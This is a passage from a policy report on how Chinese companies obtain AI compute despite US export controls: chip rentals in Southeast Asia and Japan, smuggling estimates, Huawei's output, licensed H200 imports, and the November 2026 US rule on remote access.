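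Governments can also change the rules before a dispute begins. *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many countries now insist on full operational control of cloud services and some insist on majority local ownership. In March 2026 the heads of 25 European cloud companies asked the EU to add tests of ownership and "effective control" to its Cloud and AI Development Act, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026). These companies compete with the American hyperscalers and would profit from such tests, but the tests would also address the actual problem, which is that an American company can still control data after it is moved to Paris.

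American companies have responded with "sovereign" clouds. The Republic of Agora (2025), in a reprint of the CSIS paper, reports that these range from software controls on an ordinary cloud to separate, isolated data centres, and that Amazon planned to spend 7.8 billion euros on its European version. An American order to the parent company may be hard to carry out if local staff hold the only credentials and can run the system without the parent's help. But the arrangement changes little if the parent can still log in or withhold updates. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that such products increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies.

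A country that builds its own data centres still has to buy chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify. Huawei's chips are the obvious alternative, but they are slower and less cost-efficient, and the US government has warned that companies using them may face criminal penalties. Building is also risky. Delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks were reported for a quarter of the French and Dutch projects in the study and 30 percent of those in Malaysia.

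Host countries have some bargaining power because both American and Chinese companies want to build there. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world*, argue that this gives third countries choices they did not have when one power owned the whole network. They find that economic forces and these countries' own interests shape where cloud data centres are located more than great-power rivalry does. For AI, the Chinese option still looks limited. Richardson and colleagues found American and Chinese operators side by side in only five countries (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia), and the Americans usually had the larger investment.

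## Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and Japan

Chinese companies are the clearest example of companies that rent chips abroad because they cannot buy them. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and it has never allowed Nvidia to sell its Blackwell chips there. But the restrictions covered who could own a chip and where it could go. Until the United States issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, lawyers and analysts widely believed that a Chinese company could use a Blackwell chip in Malaysia or Japan over a network without breaking American law.

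Some of the early rentals were small. According to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*, Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account with A100 and H100 chips through a middleman called Yunda Technology. Zhejiang Lab, which was developing a language model called GeoGPT, considered a similar purchase because Alibaba's cloud didn't have enough capacity, but did not make it.

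Large companies later rented whole clusters. Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI* relays a Financial Times report that Chinese companies, including Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance, had steadily moved more training offshore since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. They leased capacity in Southeast Asian data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans and trained its model in China.

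The companies also used the foreign data centres to serve customers outside China. But they are not allowed to take private data out of China, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), so a company that adapts a model to a Chinese client's own records has to do it in China.

### What is known about each deal

The smallest of the big rentals is also the easiest to follow. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. According to PC Gamer's account of that report, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, which sold 32 server racks for around $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. The newspaper's sources said Indosat had already lined up INF Tech as its customer. A rack of this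 type holds 72 chips, so 32 racks would hold 2,304, which is consistent with the reported total.

PC Gamer also writes that the chips "made their way to China", which seems mistaken. Tom's Hardware and *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) both describe INF Tech as using the chips remotely while they remain in Indonesia, and the lawyers could hardly have called the deal legal if Indosat had shipped them to China. The one awkward part of the deal is that Inspur, a Chinese company the US blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company.

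Tencent's rental in Japan is larger, but the evidence that Tencent is the tenant is weaker. Datasection, a Tokyo cloud company, announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips and said one of the world's largest cloud providers would use them. Its financial results list NauNau Japan, a Tokyo firm, as the source of almost all its AI infrastructure revenue, 30.5 billion yen in the year to March 2026, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. NauNau is an intermediary, and Datasection says it must keep the final customer's name confidential.

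Unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times and Barron's identified Tencent as the customer. Asked about it, Datasection's chief executive said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable. Summaries of the deal tend to simplify it. Tan describes it as $1.2 billion for 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese provider, but according to the Financial Times text quoted by Wccftech, contracts worth more than $1.2 billion cover "a significant portion" of the 15,000. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* reports that the chips were meant for Sydney as well as Osaka. So the customer may have fewer than 15,000 chips, and some of those may be in Australia.

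ByteDance's biggest reported deal with a single operator is with Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, again citing unnamed people, that the two were planning to install 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. Aolani would buy the chips from Aivres for about $2.5 billion, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). Aolani said it was then running hardware worth about $100 million, so the purchase would be about 25 times the value of its existing hardware. Bankers began to reconsider financing the purchase after the American rule came out in November, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. It is unclear how many of the 36,000 chips Aolani has installed.

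### Why these contracts are more like leases

Several companies take part in a deal of this kind, and one company may fill two of the roles.

| Role | What the company does | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip seller | Designs the chips or builds them into servers, and sells them | Nvidia, Aivres |
| Data-centre owner | Provides the building, electricity and cooling | Bridge Data Centres |
| Cloud operator | Owns the chips and rents them out | Indosat, Datasection, Aolani |
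| Intermediary | Signs the contract with the operator and passes the capacity on | NauNau Japan |
| Tenant | Uses the chips over a network | INF Tech |

Renting through an intermediary makes the tenant hard to identify. A chip seller that asks a cloud operator for its customer list may see only the name of a small local firm. Alibaba used an arrangement like this in Malaysia, according to documents that Bloomberg reviewed. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reports that a Singapore shell company signed for the capacity, a Cayman Islands company controlled the shell, and Alibaba ultimately owned both. Alibaba apparently did this even though the rental was legal.

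Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. Customers who rent by the hour use whatever chips the operator has free, but when a customer signs for five years, the operator can buy chips, and perhaps find or build a data centre, specifically for them. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, The New York Times has described one such project, a Malaysian data centre called A201 that is due to open in 2027 and is expected to serve a single large Chinese technology company.

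The money in the Datasection deal also suggests a lease. The customer's contracts total $1.2 billion, which is $80,000 per chip if they cover all 15,000 chips and more if they cover only some. In May 2026 Datasection agreed to pay $325 million for servers holding 5,080 of the newer B300 chips, or about $64,000 per chip. A single customer has therefore promised enough to pay for the hardware and contribute to electricity, staff and profit. As long as that customer keeps paying, the operator has little risk from idle machines and can borrow more easily to buy the chips.

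A long lease gives the tenant a steady supply of chips, but it makes the tenant and the operator dependent on each other. An operator that loses a small hourly customer can soon find another, while Datasection would lose nearly all its AI revenue if NauNau left. The tenant can't take the chips with it if a government orders the operator to disconnect it. Nvidia also tried to limit operators' reliance on Chinese tenants. Before the November rule, it had said it would not sell to companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese customers, according to Akshita Singh in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. Datasection would probably have exceeded that limit if its main customer is Tencent.

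### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud operator, shows how hard it is to tell a legal rental from smuggling. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of the Chinese games company 7Road. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 chips, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Thairath. More than half of the chips were Blackwells. The imports made it Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Alibaba was Megaspeed's largest customer and had also lent it money through subsidiaries in June 2024, according to a Financial Times report cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

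If those chips are in Malaysia and Indonesia and Alibaba uses them from China, American rules allowed Megaspeed's business when it made the deals. Sending any of them on to China without a licence would have been diversion, which is a crime. The suspicion rests largely on the number of chips. Crypto News Navigator reports that Megaspeed's trade records show more chips arriving than investigators could match to working servers. That gap is a good reason to inspect the data centres, but it doesn't prove diversion, because a fast-growing operator will always have some hardware waiting to be installed.

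The US Commerce Department opened a case on Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The next month American officials visited Megaspeed with the Singapore authorities, and Nvidia put it on a "no-sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, and Singapore's police opened their own case in December 2025. By mid-November 2026 the American authorities had not announced any charges or established that chips had been diverted, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

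Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of illegal transfers and that it followed all export rules. Nvidia said the same month that its own review had found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. But C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

Nvidia's review also seems inconsistent with its no-sell list. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing, either from Nvidia or through other companies. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

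Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry is checking with customs whether any AI chips held by Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, have left the country. The ministry says that Speedmatrix leases space in Malaysian data centres and needs no permit to import the chips. Since July 2025, though, companies have needed a permit to send advanced American chips out of Malaysia, and the ministry never gave Speedmatrix one. A physical count would be a more direct check, since Megaspeed can show inspectors only the chips it still has.

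### What the rented clusters could train

To judge what these clusters are worth, we can compare them with a very large training run. As of September 2025, the largest run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of that speed. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would then perform

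2,300 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.07 × 10¹⁸ operations per second,

and the run would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2.07 × 10¹⁸) = 242 million seconds, or about 7.7 years.

No developer would wait that long, because the chips and the model would both be out of date before the training finished.

Training a smaller model is more realistic. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the number needed for the big run.

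| Cluster | B200-class chips | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 70-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 7.7 years | 23 days |
| Datasection, if the customer has every chip | 15,000 | 14 months | 4 days |
| ByteDance and Aolani, if completed | 36,000 | 6 months | 1.5 days |

INF Tech can therefore train a respectable model of its own in under a month. It could also adapt, or fine-tune, a much larger one. By the same rule, training a trillion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens of specialised financial text would take about eight hours. Tan similarly concludes that the cluster is big enough to fine-tune frontier models but "orders of magnitude" too small to train new ones. That slightly overstates the gap, since finishing the big run in three months would take about 71,000 chips, or 31 times what INF Tech has.

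The Datasection cluster could complete a fifth of the big run in three months, which is enough for a strong model but probably not a record-breaking one. Its chips would have to work as a single cluster, which would be difficult because Osaka and Sydney are so far apart. Serving users is easier to split between sites. If each running copy of a model takes 36 chips, in line with the few dozen that Sastry and colleagues suggest, 15,000 chips across the two cities could run about 400 copies. Of the three clusters, only ByteDance's could complete the big run in a reasonable time, but it is the one whose financing is in doubt.

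All these times are rough, because developers can train faster at lower precision and a badly connected cluster may not reach 40 percent. The target has probably grown too, because developers have had more than a year since September 2025 to start bigger runs.

### Why tenants prefer third countries

Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States, which has far more of them, and the November 2026 rule left that option open. Tan thinks some probably did, although there is little public information about it. But nearly all the large rentals that reporters have found are in third countries.

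According to Tan, this is because Chinese companies know the American government can gather intelligence more easily inside its own borders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. A Chinese developer would therefore have good reason to keep an unreleased model off servers in the United States.

That explanation is an inference that no tenant has confirmed, and it fits some landlords better than others. Moving from Virginia to an American operator's data centre in Malaysia gives limited protection if the American government can still demand information from the operator. Renting from Datasection or Aolani gives more protection. Yet ByteDance is also linked to a large Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, so either it accepts some risk of surveillance or it couldn't find enough chips elsewhere.

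Practical reasons may matter as much. Southeast Asian sites are close to the foreign customers that Alibaba and ByteDance want to win, and developers there have been building quickly for tenants willing to sign long contracts. The preference could also change. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal in November 2026 that Chinese companies were looking into American and European data centres, which they would rent through local firms with no obvious connection to China. The insiders called this risky and said clusters big enough to train new models would be hard to find.

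### How much Chinese companies rent in total

Nobody, apparently including the American government, knows how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia and Japan. In August 2026 the enforcement arm of BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, was still drawing up a list of the countries where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely. Outside researchers have to work from news reports, company filings and tenders.

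| Estimate | Rented compute (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (range 0.6–1.8 million) | More than a third |
| King, May 2026 | Between 670,000 and 9 million | Not given |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | About 1 million | 22 percent |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About a fifth |

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives the widest range of estimates. She starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and subtracts sales to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and capacity set aside for leading American developers. That leaves an upper limit of about 9 million that anyone could rent. Chinese companies rent less than this because other customers use clouds too. Her lower limit is the total of the rentals that journalists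 have reported, and she thinks the true figure is probably near it if the reports are accurate.

For its April estimate, ChinaTalk gave each known project a range of possible sizes, drew random values from those ranges many times, and scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. The ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor was the most uncertain item. ChinaTalk also asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, but none would answer.

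Much of ChinaTalk's estimate of a million H100-equivalents is guesswork, because the individual deals account for little more than a third of it. Counting a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, the INF Tech, Datasection and Aolani clusters would come to about 133,000 H100-equivalents, even if Chinese tenants had every chip, including those that Aolani may never receive. Megaspeed's imports might add another 240,000, if half are Blackwells of that class and the rest match an H100, for a total of about 373,000. But any Megaspeed chips that went to China belong in the estimate of smuggling instead, and any still in boxes belong in neither estimate.

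A single site could account for a large part of the compute that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a campus in Johor with an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, double its capacity in April. Epoch does not know who owns the chips. If Chinese companies rent most of them, the campus supplies nearly half of the compute they rent, but estimates of that total may be too high if they rent none.

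The researchers' agreement on about a million is weaker support than it looks, because they draw on many of the same news reports. Tests of finished models provide some separate evidence that Chinese developers are getting Blackwells somewhere. Rimjhim Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Blackwells in recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. His analysis can't show whether the companies rented or smuggled the chips.

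ChinaTalk's estimate of the share of China's compute that is rented fell from more than a third in April to a fifth in November, even though its figure for rentals rose. The share fell because a new model raised its estimate of China's total compute from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to perhaps 6 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the 2026 total at 4.6 million and expected rentals to reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The rule of November 2026 makes that forecast doubtful.

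The one-fifth figure may also understate how much the rentals matter for training. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models, because they tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. Distance probably doesn't keep Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. ChinaTalk had argued in April that it probably would, but Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly been training models on rented chips abroad since 2025.

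## What China can get without renting abroad

If Chinese companies lost all their foreign rentals, China would lose about a fifth of its AI compute. It would still have about 4.8 million H100-equivalents according to ChinaTalk's figures for November 2026, or about 3.6 million according to those of the Institute for Progress. The remaining compute comes from Chinese chipmakers, licensed imports, smuggling and chips bought in earlier years.

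### Chips made in China

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on average. Huawei's output is therefore equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to about 23 million, which puts Huawei's total at under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the high end of the estimate. American companies can also get compute from Google's TPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s.

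These figures probably overstate what Huawei's chips can do, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and leaves more of each chip's capacity idle. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's production. An AI chip has a processor that does the arithmetic and, beside it, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply the data. Most HBM comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. The United States restricted sales of it to China in December 2024, but by then Chinese buyers had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that most of these went to Huawei and will run out in 2026.

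Epoch estimated Huawei's output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. The table's last column counts an Ascend 950 as half an H100 and assigns the rest of Epoch's total to the 910C.

| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
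| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than 40 percent of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on foreign memory. Without it, Huawei would produce about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI also forecasts that Huawei could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. That forecast leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, which account for most of what Huawei can make without foreign memory today. Huawei could make more of them, but its published plans do not include any, and the slower memory makes the chips less useful for many tasks. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could give it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

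Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses these chips, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 by August 2026, and expects 141,000 in early 2028. Analysts infer that a building is in use when satellite images of its cooling towers show coloured marks from moving fans or, sometimes, water vapour.

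Under the assumptions used earlier for the rented clusters, Horinger could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about six months, as fast as the cluster ByteDance planned in Malaysia. But its buildings would have to work as one cluster, and Huawei's software would have to match the efficiency assumed for Nvidia's. The site uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice OpenAI's average at the end of 2025.

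### Licensed imports

The weaker H20 used to be China's main legal AI chip import. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025. Because the chip is slow, that came to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then limited imports, and sales did not resume.

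The H200 is a much better chip, as fast as an H100 but with more memory. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the January 2026 rules required case-by-case review and independent testing in the United States, and capped shipments at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. Chips that passed through the United States on their way to China also faced a 25 percent tariff. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

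Beijing was less keen. The first deliveries arrived in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies to use Nvidia chips for training and preferably Chinese ones for inference.

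The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold the rest in earlier quarters or not yet counted them as sales, or the stockpile may be smaller than reported.

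On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why. The decision cost it little, because licensed chips sold to China brought in about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, which was $107.6 billion (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*).

If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026, and Beijing could let them in whenever it liked. China's shortage is therefore partly its government's choice. Chinese companies are also looking for other chips that American export rules allow. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

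### Older chips

China also has the chips it bought before the rules tightened. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, mostly H20s and H800s, another reduced-performance model. Epoch's figures imply that legal imports and Chinese production together had supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

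The US government can't easily take these chips back or switch them off, but they matter less each year. They made up about 6 percent of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and if the world's stock triples again in 2026, their share will fall to 2 percent.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, which would be about a third of the country's total AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. Nobody can count these chips directly, so Epoch estimated how many left legal supply chains and how many reached buyers in China, then combined the results.

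Epoch estimated how much computing power had left legal supply chains by first adding up allegations from court cases and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of that total. One is the American prosecution of people linked to the server maker Supermicro, over equipment worth $2.5 billion. The other is the allegation against Megaspeed, which the company denies. Epoch then reduced the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and increased it for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had found between 10 and 80 percent of the trade. Its median estimate was about 530,000.

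Epoch estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024, it used a range of 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips each. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips. Epoch thinks about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so the total smuggled would be 120,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 146,000. Epoch's own calculation used the full ranges and included 2025, giving a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for both years.

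The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely heavily on guesses about what journalists and investigators missed. C4ADS searched six months of government records for diverted chips and says its count is almost certainly too low.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records described earlier comes to $3.2 billion of servers. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, regards this as a pattern that smuggling could produce. Smuggled chips would plausibly appear only in the Chinese records, since China doesn't forbid the sale of chips that the United States controls. At the price implied by the Supermicro case, about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, $3.2 billion would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 90,000 if smugglers charged twice as much. But some of the servers may have been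 ordinary ones, or may have reached China legally by a route the Malaysian figures recorded differently.

The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that Malaysian customs officers seized chips worth more than 100 million ringgit, or about $24 million, in five linked cases. That is less than 1 percent of the gap in the trade records, and the officials did not say where the chips were going.

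Adding these sources together gives a rough total for the end of 2026.

| Source | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| Legal imports and Chinese chips, through 2025 | 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips, through 2025 | 660,000 |
| Chinese chips made in 2026 | 1.1 million |
| Licensed H200s admitted in 2026 | Under 100,000 |
| Total | About 3 million |

The 2026 figure for Chinese chips uses Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei makes 80 percent of them. The total leaves out the graphics cards and any chips smuggled in 2026. If smuggling continued at its 2025 pace of about 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, the total would reach 3.5 million, close to the Institute for Progress's figure. China could therefore do a lot of AI work without renting abroad, but it would have less compute than Google alone had a year earlier.

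### Does denial work, or does it build a rival?

On one reading of these figures, the chip supply is a chokepoint, because China has had four years to replace Nvidia and is still far from doing so. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. American and allied controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC.

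The prices buyers pay for Nvidia's H200s also suggest that Huawei's chips can't do the same job. According to CNA, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China in October 2026, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

Others argue that denying China computing power is creating a domestic chip industry that will make the denial useless. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out that Chinese chip development sped up as American controls tightened, and that some Chinese developers have begun to train models on domestic chips. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would take about half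 of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Huawei has also grown faster than many people expected. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used a deliberately generous forecast that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch now thinks Huawei did make that many. But the same forecast put Huawei at only 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia was growing too. So far, the Council has been right that Huawei's growth would not be enough.

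More memory would help, since SMIC already has room to make many more processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's AI chips. CXMT, China's main memory maker, is expanding quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory would grow from about 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period. The total computing power gap between Nvidia and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM would therefore fall only from about 200-fold to 100-fold.

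It is also unclear how much of Huawei's growth is due to American controls. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing kept most of the chips out, so it would probably support Chinese chipmakers even if the controls ended. But Beijing may distrust American suppliers because Washington has cut off Chinese companies before, as Farrell and Newman expected.

The argument that US export restrictions defeat themselves is much stronger for finished chips than for the memory and machines needed to make them. Restrictions on finished chips push customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia to Huawei, and those customers find faults in Huawei's software and help to improve it. Restrictions on memory and chip-making machines limit how many chips Huawei can sell and how good they are.

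Chinese models trail American ones commercially. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue is a poor measure of how good the models are, because Chinese companies give many of them away. A strong Chinese model is also weak evidence of how good Chinese chips are if its developer trained it on rented or smuggled Nvidia hardware.

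A large model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be better evidence. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. The numbers are at least possible. Suppose each chip is half as fast as an H100, the cluster achieves 20 percent of its peak speed and the model learns from 10 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training would take about five months, or less if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can already train very large models, though not as quickly or cheaply as Nvidia's.

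Whether that is enough depends on what China wants the compute for. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so Chinese developers would struggle to match the largest American training runs. But it would equal most of what the world had bought by the end of 2025, which might be enough for a government that wanted AI for its army or factories.

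## The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

Rented chips supply about a fifth of China's AI compute, and for years American export controls barely applied to them. BIS, the bureau that writes those controls, advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's reasoning that the provider is not exporting anything because it "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

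BIS treated software in much the same way. Offering a controlled program for download abroad was an export, but letting foreigners use it on an American server was not, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

That distinction makes sense if the worry is that a foreign buyer will keep a machine or copy its design, since someone renting it remotely can do neither. But an AI developer mainly wants the result of the computation, which a renter gets too. When our Brazilian company finishes training in Virginia, it has the model even if it never owned a chip.

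### Earlier attempts to control rentals

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened its chip controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new version restricted shipments to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule left unclear whether a chip in Malaysia is "for" a Chinese company that only rents it. BIS knew that cloud rental posed risks, because it asked the public to comment on them, as Mondaq reports.

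The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, with close allies at the top and China at the bottom. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), the rule was also meant to limit China's use of data centres abroad.

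Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but that month the Trump administration told officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) not to enforce it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS instead warned chip suppliers to treat a cloud provider's training of models for Chinese companies as a "red flag" for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A red flag obliges the seller to investigate but doesn't forbid the rental.

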